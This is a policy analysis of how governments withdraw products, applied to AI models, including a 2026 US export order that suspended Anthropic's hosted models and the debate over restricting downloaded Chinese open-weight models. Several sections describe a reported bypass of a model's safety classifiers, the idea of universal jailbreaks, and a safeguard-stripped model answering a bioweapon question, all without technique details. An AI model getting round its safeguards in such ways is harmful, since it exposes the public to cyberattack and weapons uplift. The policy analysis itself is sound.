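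The rules for foreign-made drones were less strict at first. In December 2025 the FCC stopped approving new models but let companies import and sell any model it had already approved. In early July 2026 DroneXL (2026) reported that approved drones from DJI and Autel, two Chinese makers, were still legal to buy and fly. On 17 July the FCC proposed ending imports and sales of approved equipment from nine other companies. It suspected eight of them of selling copies of equipment already on its list of threats. The proposal would let people keep using drones they had bought.

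### What the law allows

Governments can usually change the rules for the future more easily than they can attach new penalties to the past. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a woman who had been sexually harassed at work sought damages under a law that Congress passed while her appeal was pending. The US Supreme Court ruled against her because courts presume that a new law doesn't change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. Congress can make civil laws retroactive in this way, but the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment. The Court added that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets someone's plans. For example, a new gambling ban harms a person who has already started building a casino, but it applies only to future gambling.

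The US Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use. Reuter and Mouzos report the legal scholar Franklin Zimring's view that a new American gun ban would probably have to offer compensation. But courts have often upheld restrictions without requiring it. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, even those acquired lawfully, partly because owners could still keep the objects or give them away. The FCC's sales bans leave owners in a similar position. In 2020, a federal appeals court also rejected a claim against Maryland for banning possession of rapid-fire trigger devices without paying their owners.

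EU law protects *legitimate expectations*, but a company can usually invoke this principle only if the authorities gave it precise and unconditional assurances. It can't count on the rules staying the same, especially if a careful business would have foreseen a change. Rules that apply to events already completed, however, need a special justification. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Czech challenge to stricter gun rules that was based partly on legitimate expectations. An AI developer with a written promise from a regulator would therefore have a much better case than one that launched a model before any rule existed.

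### What made withdrawal easier

Governments were best at withdrawing products when they knew who had them. Having few owners also helped, but the 126 Huawei and ZTE applications show that this isn't enough if the owners depend on the product and can't replace it quickly. The availability of a replacement may matter as much as the number of owners.

Compensation almost certainly helped, but it is hard to say how much because the Australian and New Zealand buybacks combined payment with the threat of prosecution. In Australia, about two thirds of the shooting association members who gave an opinion were satisfied with what they received. But the promise of payment can also encourage people to buy. Reuter and Mouzos point out that repeated buybacks guarantee gun owners a minimum price, which makes buying a gun less financially risky. Kaplow makes a similar objection to relief in general.

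If a product depends on updates or a network, its maker can make it less useful without finding each owner. This worked with Kaspersky's antivirus software because it loses value quickly without updates, but it would do little to a rifle, which needs neither updates nor a network.

How easily people can copy a product may matter most. New Zealand's police crushed each gun in three places, so recovering 70 percent of the guns left 30 percent. The same recovery rate for copies of a computer file may achieve almost nothing, because anyone who still has a copy can make unlimited others.

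### The same tests for AI models

A hosted model is easy to withdraw by all of these tests, because the provider knows who its customers are and has nothing to recover from them. The main difficulty, as with the rural telephone companies, is replacing the product. A hospital or software firm that has built its work around one model needs time to test another, so a government that wants a quick withdrawal should find out what the customers can switch to.

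Suppose ten firms have the weights under contract. The government could pay them generously and send inspectors, as the FCC does. When one telephone company refused to let inspectors in, the FCC proposed a fine of $14,000. But a firm that deletes the weights in front of an inspector may have another copy, and cutting off updates wouldn't stop the model from working. The recall would also succeed only if every firm complied. The table gives the chance of this if each decides independently.

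| Chance that each holder complies | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A compliance rate of 95 percent would be excellent for a gun buyback. But if ten holders of a model's weights each had a 95 percent chance of complying, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one kept a copy. The danger is limited because a firm that secretly keeps a copy may never publish it, and large firms have a lot to lose if they are caught. Even so, a government should probably choose the holders carefully and keep their number small.

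Model weights that people have downloaded worldwide meet almost none of the conditions for a successful withdrawal. Compensation would be worse than useless, because anyone could download a new copy, hand it in for payment and keep another. The FCC's approach of banning sales but not use is more realistic, but it would slow a model's spread only to the extent that people get it from businesses rather than from each other.

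## What happened when a government had a hosted AI model withdrawn?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that ended access to two hosted AI models worldwide. Their developer, Anthropic, switched them off in under five hours. Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment, by contrast, has already taken more than six years.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the public version. Its *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange, blocked requests that might help a cyberattack.

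| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Export directive | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Partial clearance | Nobody | Over 100 US institutions, once reconnected |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Nobody until the next day | The same institutions |
| 1 July | Access returns | The public | The same institutions, with more to follow |

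### From a phone call to a shutdown

Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

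Accounts of the next day differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly".

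The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

The bypass may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations, many of them foreign, to get an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off the telecoms company when the government asked.

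### Why a rule about foreigners affected Americans

According to the text quoted by News Times (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying the models to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It did not tell Anthropic to close the models. The term "foreign person" includes everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so the order covered many people living in the United States.

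Anthropic could obey the order only by suspending both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves nationality. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

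Business customers made sorting users even harder. Many companies connect a model to their own software, which sends it requests automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for such companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that foreign employees might be using the models through these connections without logging in to Anthropic's service.

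The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic maintains that it was minor. The company tested less capable models that were already available and found that many could produce the same results as Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. One result in Amazon's report went further than the others, but every model Anthropic tried could match it, even the company's small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is Anthropic's own account of tests it ran while it badly wanted its product back.

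Some outside experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report because Anthropic asked her to assess it. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed his open letter asking the government to reverse the order.

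The government described a much more serious problem. Sacks wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". But the government did not publish its evidence. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The Commerce Department, which had issued the order, includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic said the centre's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

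The two sides may also have been judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had let people do, while officials seem to have worried more about what else might get through, since only the safeguards separated Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5. If Amazon could find one gap within days, others probably existed. Anthropic admits this and expects someone to eventually find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though no tester had found one when the government acted. Anthropic replies that every company's safeguards have gaps, so a rule that one narrow gap justifies a recall would stop almost all new releases.

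The public evidence does not show that the shutdown reduced the risk of a cyberattack. If Anthropic's tests are right, this bypass added almost no risk, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same results from Kimi K2.7. Meanwhile, the organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access to it for two weeks.

The shutdown could still have prevented harm if someone was about to find a more serious bypass, but there is no public sign of this. It may also have made Anthropic act faster. The repair didn't technically require a shutdown, because Anthropic could have updated its classifiers while the model was running, as hosts routinely do. But if Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic had declined to make the repair until the government forced it to.

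### The terms of return

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations without a licence. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the list had more than 100 organisations, all American. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so employees' nationality no longer had to be checked. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

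Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block bypasses that nobody has found yet. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked many harmless requests, because Anthropic had deliberately left a wide safety margin around the dangerous ones. When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to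 an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic promised that if a later model substantially advances abilities that matter to national security, government evaluators will get early access to the model and its safeguards and can test both before a broad release. The company also promised to notify the government quickly of serious bypasses of safeguards and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

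Much of this extended what Anthropic was already doing. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and the US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection. If so, the government could have acted before 9 June, and a delay then would have disrupted far fewer people.

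Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating how severe a bypass is. The draft scores how far a bypass takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could learn the technique. If officials had used such a scale in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same measurements. But companies that sell AI models would be helping to decide which flaws count as serious.

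### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the department has often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, but that the breadth of the Anthropic order is unprecedented.

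Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, because his order applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain how the models would be used for military intelligence. Lutnick also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

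Even if the department may control the models, it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting them. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who gives controlled chip designs to a French colleague has exported them to France. But somebody who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The department has previously held that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

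The government could answer that a rival developer can extract a model's abilities by *distillation*, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with the reverse engineering of ordinary software, which companies usually distribute as object code, the form that a computer runs but people can't easily read. With a lot of work, an expert can turn object code back into something like the original source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. If the risk of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

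Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and considers its authority plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop controlled items, which may include tools for cyberattacks, so some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. That would support blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, so the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to it.

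Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The order might also conflict with free speech law, since courts, including a panel in *Bernstein*, had treated published code as speech.

Anthropic, which faced possible criminal penalties, objected to the order but obeyed it on the first evening. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order. A week later the Commerce Department lifted the controls, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. An order of doubtful legality can therefore remove a hosted model as quickly as a clearly lawful one, and may end before a court can rule on it.

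### A limit that nobody published

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached Mythos's level, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the government. The government did not publish a definition of that level. The US executive order of 2 June, which asks developers to show certain models to the government before release, also relies on a classified threshold, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

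Computer manufacturers could check their machines against the old export limits, which were published, but in June 2026 an AI developer had no comparable way to find out whether its next model would need permission. That month, OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

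Four members of Congress from both parties raised the problem with Lutnick in a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested all models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

Without a standard, it was also hard to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, according to Fortune (2026).

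Anthropic objected that the June order had come without a transparent legal process or a sound technical basis, but it did not object to the government having the power to withdraw a model. Amodei had argued earlier that month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism.

### What customers lost

Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model "integral to building and operating its platform" in a complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company said each day without the model eroded its ability to survive, according to TechSpot.

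Fable 5 had been available for only about three days, so most customers can't have depended on it much. Many could return to the model they had used the week before. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be far more disruptive. Even a simple switch takes some work, because a company may need to find every program that calls the old model and check that it can still keep its promises to clients with the replacement.

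Partners in Project Glasswing probably lost more. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the partners had no equal substitute.

Anthropic later warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

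### How allied governments reacted

The order made no exception for allies. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. A European Commission spokesman said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about relying on a single provider for critical systems.

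Politicians in several European countries called for AI systems that the US government could not turn off, and developers elsewhere saw a commercial opportunity. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. They treat this as a response to the ban, but training a leading model takes much longer than a day, so only the timing and the advertising can have been a response. It is too early to say how many customers changed suppliers because of the withdrawal, but a government that uses this power often will give foreign customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can withdraw.

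Access for allies remained uncertain after the controls ended. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its June release. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American organisations received it, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic did not explain why, and British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist.

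## Can an open-weight model be restricted after people have downloaded it?

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than its rivals. K3 was a hosted model until 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights for anyone to download, as Sharma recounts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). From then on, a government could only pressure the websites, companies and people that handle copies.

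### The debate over Kimi K3

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the US administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese open-weight models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies may not supply with American technology without a licence. A panel from several agencies later approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

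K3 revived these ideas. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, and Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to train K3. But by late July, Notebookcheck reports, Kratsios was explicitly defending open models and the government had issued no order, regulation or ban.

More than 230 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). They argued that open weights increase competition, let customers control their own data, and give people who defend computer systems tools as good as the attackers'. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after they release them and that modified versions are difficult to trace, but they still wanted the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

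Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted limits on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang was less worried and said that excellent open models "should be used".

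Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with K3. David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei's proposals would slow Chinese rivals, though they would also require tests of Anthropic's own models.

In early August the White House settled part of the question with a voluntary framework under which companies submit closed models for review before release. Axios reports that the framework explicitly excludes open models after their release. It did not settle what to do about Chinese models, which officials were treating separately.

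### How much hardware a model needs

The remaining controls depend heavily on a model's size, because a computer has to hold the weights in memory to run the model at a useful speed. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, in which case K3's weights alone would need 5,600 gigabytes. *Quantisation* stores each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed for the weights by three quarters, but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

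The table shows the arithmetic for K3, DeepSeek's R1 and two typical smaller model sizes. The last column assumes data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each and excludes the extra memory a model needs while running.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Minimum hardware at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 chips |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | 5 chips |
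| Medium model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1 chip |
| Small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A good laptop |

In practice, someone running the 4-bit version of K3 would probably use three servers with eight chips each. At illustrative prices of $30,000 to buy a chip and $3 an hour to rent one, the chips would cost $720,000 to buy, far too much for a hobbyist. Renting them would cost $72 an hour, or about $3,500 for a weekend, which a criminal group that expects to steal millions could easily pay.

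So K3's size makes most of its users depend on a data centre, but not necessarily on a company that knows they are using K3. This hardware barrier also gets lower with time. Developers can use distillation to pass some of a large model's abilities to a small one, and a restriction on the large model would not apply to the small one unless the law covered both.

### Download sites

The US government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take K3 down. As with WizardLM 2, this would stop people who only look for the model there. But Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that people share such models as *torrents*, which users download from each other rather than from a central site. Chinese download sites would also stay open.

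A model's large size does little to stop people from copying it. At 4 bits per weight, K3 is a 1,400-gigabyte file, which takes about three hours to download over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second. A company that expects a ban can download a copy first, much as Chinese companies stockpiled Nvidia's chips, but the copy costs almost nothing.

### Cloud hosting

Cloud companies host models in two ways. Some run a model themselves and charge customers for each request, so they know which model they are offering. Others rent out servers on which customers run whatever they like. A ban on hosting K3 would quickly end the first kind of service for that model in the United States. To enforce the ban on rented servers, the company would have to inspect its customers' files or ask them what they were running, and customers could lie.

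The liability order that officials considered in 2025 could have had much the same effect as a ban. No host can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws, and a cautious company would rather drop a cheap model than accept unlimited liability for it. A narrower rule might make hosts liable only if they failed to check who their customers were or ignored signs of an attack. That would give them a reason to be careful without making them give up hosting.

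The US can also influence hosts in other countries. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that US chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. In 2025 Malaysia's government launched an AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, and Sharma reports that it retracted the announcement within a day under US pressure. But a government willing to displease the US can let its companies host any model they choose.

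Moonshot itself exerts control through hosts. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. Moonshot can find the businesses that make a lot of money from the model, even though it can't find everyone who has a copy.

### Business use

A ban on business use would affect many more people than a ban on hosting. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of how American companies use Chinese models. They looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies were using the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

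Chinese models attract users mostly because of their low price. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase nearly halved its spending on AI after it began using Chinese models, even though it was using AI more.

The chairmen found that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and the product's buyers may never learn where the model came from. Replacing the model can take months of work. The chairmen compare the situation to the Huawei and ZTE equipment in rural telephone networks, but models are harder to find than that equipment, because an inspector can see a radio on a tower.

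The scope of a ban would also be unclear. Suppose a company trains K3 further on its own records, then uses the result to train a smaller model. The smaller model contains none of K3's original weights, but it learned from K3's answers. Excluding such models would let companies get around the ban easily, but covering them would require companies to have records of every model's ancestry, which many developers don't provide.

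Large companies would probably obey a ban anyway, because they have employees who might report them and customers who ask about security. According to Tom's Hardware, officials told Axios that they might not need a ban, because purchasing rules, the threat of the Entity List and public criticism could persuade companies to drop the models. This is quicker than passing a law, but it gives companies no clear rule to follow and no decision to appeal.

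### Government purchasing

Governments can restrict what they buy without restricting anyone else. Sharma observes that every restriction on Chinese models that Congress had enacted worked this way. In December 2025, for instance, the annual defence law required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two newer proposals that go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. A software company that uses a Chinese model would then have to replace it, give up its government customers, or maintain two products. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot. It also covers "derivative models", meaning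 those substantially derived from a restricted model by further training, distillation, compression or merging.

These rules could influence companies that sell mainly to private customers, since few want to lose the chance of a government contract. But while a purchasing rule protects the government's own systems, it doesn't stop anyone from using K3 to attack them.

### Sanctions on the developer

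Sanctions punish the company that made the model, but downloaded copies keep working even if that company goes bankrupt. The Entity List has had little effect on existing weights. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, is on the list but still publishes its weights, and Coinbase runs one of its models. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US standards agency NIST identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable at cyberattacks of any open-weight model released so far.

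Sanctions could do more to slow the next model. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new US rule that moves towards cutting off this access. From 19 November, the rule places a licence requirement on data centres that use advanced American chips to provide significant computing to Chinese companies. It targets Chinese companies' access to chips, so it seems not to affect a French host that runs a downloaded copy of K3 for French customers.

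Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks export controls can work after a model's weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible chokepoint because a buyer can't copy them.

A delay matters because old models lose their appeal. Sharma argues that countries depend on a Chinese developer for its next release, since they already have the current one permanently. A business that wants to keep up with competitors also depends on the next release. An attacker depends on it less, because they only need a model good enough to find flaws in a particular bank's software and may not care that a better one exists.

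### Criminal penalties

Breaking into a bank's network is a crime whatever software the attacker uses. A legislature could set longer sentences for attackers who use an AI model, but this would probably deter few people who expect to get away with it. Making it a crime to publish a model with its safeguards removed would be more useful, because one skilled person's upload can supply thousands of others.

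A ban on possessing a model would be harder to justify. Police could rarely detect a copy on a private computer, and some people keep models without safeguards in order to test them. Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, tested one such Chinese model by asking how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites this test as evidence of the danger. A possession ban without a research exception would have made the test illegal.

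### What the United States had adopted

By early December 2026 the government had limited its own use of some Chinese models and their developers' access to chips, but it had not banned private use. Zhou found no broad commercial ban in mid-October, and the House chairmen's report of 20 November still cautioned companies rather than citing a ban.

| Measure | Latest known position | Whom it affects |
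|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek from Pentagon systems | Law since December 2025 | Defense Department |
| Entity List entry for Zhipu | In force | Zhipu and its suppliers |
| Entity List entry for DeepSeek | Panel approved it; administration held off in June 2026 | DeepSeek and its suppliers |
| Liability for hosts of Chinese models | Unresolved in August 2026 | Cloud companies |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in October 2026 | Federal agencies and their software suppliers |
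| Section 1651 of the defence bill | Proposal in October 2026 | Defense Department |
| Limits on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Data centres with Chinese customers |

The defence bill was the proposal most likely to become law, because Congress passes one every year. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

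The administration had also limited its own options with an executive order of 2 June. The order rules out mandatory licensing for developing or distributing AI models, as K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) points out, but a president can replace an executive order at any time.

### Are published weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including the publication of information. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. He thinks any system for licensing them should include free speech protections either way.

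The argument for protection builds on *Bernstein*, in which a panel of judges accepted that source code is speech. Researchers learn from published weights, and an order not to publish them looks like a prior restraint. People also have a right to receive publications from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring Americans to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. An American who wants to download K3 could make a similar argument, though Moonshot, as a foreign company abroad, probably couldn't.

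The argument against free-speech protection for weights is that people mostly use them to make a computer do something. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order that forbade a magazine to post it online, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The court did so even though copies were already on many other websites. So a court might allow a restriction on weights even if it considers them speech and the restriction can't remove every copy.

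The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) may help the government further. It upheld a law that stopped app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok while a Chinese company controlled the app. But the Court relied on TikTok's collection of Americans' personal data, and a copy of K3 on an offline computer sends no data to China. The decision therefore seems to support a rule about hosts more than a ban on downloads. Sharma doubts that a true download ban would be lawful.

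US export rules generally don't cover software that is already widely disseminated, according to Harvard Law Review. In January 2025, the government first controlled the export of some AI model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how that rule followed the same principle by excluding weights that a developer had published. The government withdrew the rule a few months later.

The exception is part of a regulation, so the Commerce Department could narrow it. In the 1990s the department denied a similar exception to encryption software. But an export control is poorly suited to keeping a Chinese model out of the United States, since an American who downloads K3 from China is importing it. The control would apply more naturally to an American website that sends copies abroad, though most people there could get them from someone else.

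Financial sanctions have a similar gap. The law behind most of them does not let the president block trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. Judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked an attempt to restrict TikTok. It is still unclear whether this exception covers model weights.

### Would ending lawful hosting reduce harm?

MacCarthy thinks a ban on dangerous open-weight models could work. People would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company like Amazon, and both are subject to US law. The models would still be available underground, but ordinary companies and users would avoid them, as they avoid stolen credit cards. He compares this to gun control, which governments consider worthwhile even though some criminals keep their guns.

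The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, holds the opposite view. He argues that people around the world share published weights within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while attackers abroad would still download the model.

Both could be right, because MacCarthy is mostly describing how many people use a model, and Peng is mostly describing how many use it for attacks. Suppose 100,000 people use a model, 99,000 of them through lawful hosts. Fifty of the users are criminals, and 40 of those run their own copy or use a host in a country without the ban. Ending lawful hosting removes 99 percent of the use but stops only 10 of the 50 criminals. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones, but they illustrate how use could fall sharply without a similar fall in harm.

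MacCarthy overstates how much attackers need American companies, since they can use torrents, foreign clouds or their own machines. But Peng's argument works better for a small model than for K3. Downloading K3 takes hours and running it takes a room of expensive equipment, so an attacker without much money or skill probably depends on a host. A ban might stop many such people for a while, but it would hardly affect a foreign intelligence agency.

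There is some evidence that attackers use cheap open models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and the centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

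This supports the view that open models matter to real attackers, but it doesn't show how many attacks a restriction would have prevented. The attackers who used open models might have bought resold access instead, and a rise in attacks after September isn't enough to tell which model caused it.

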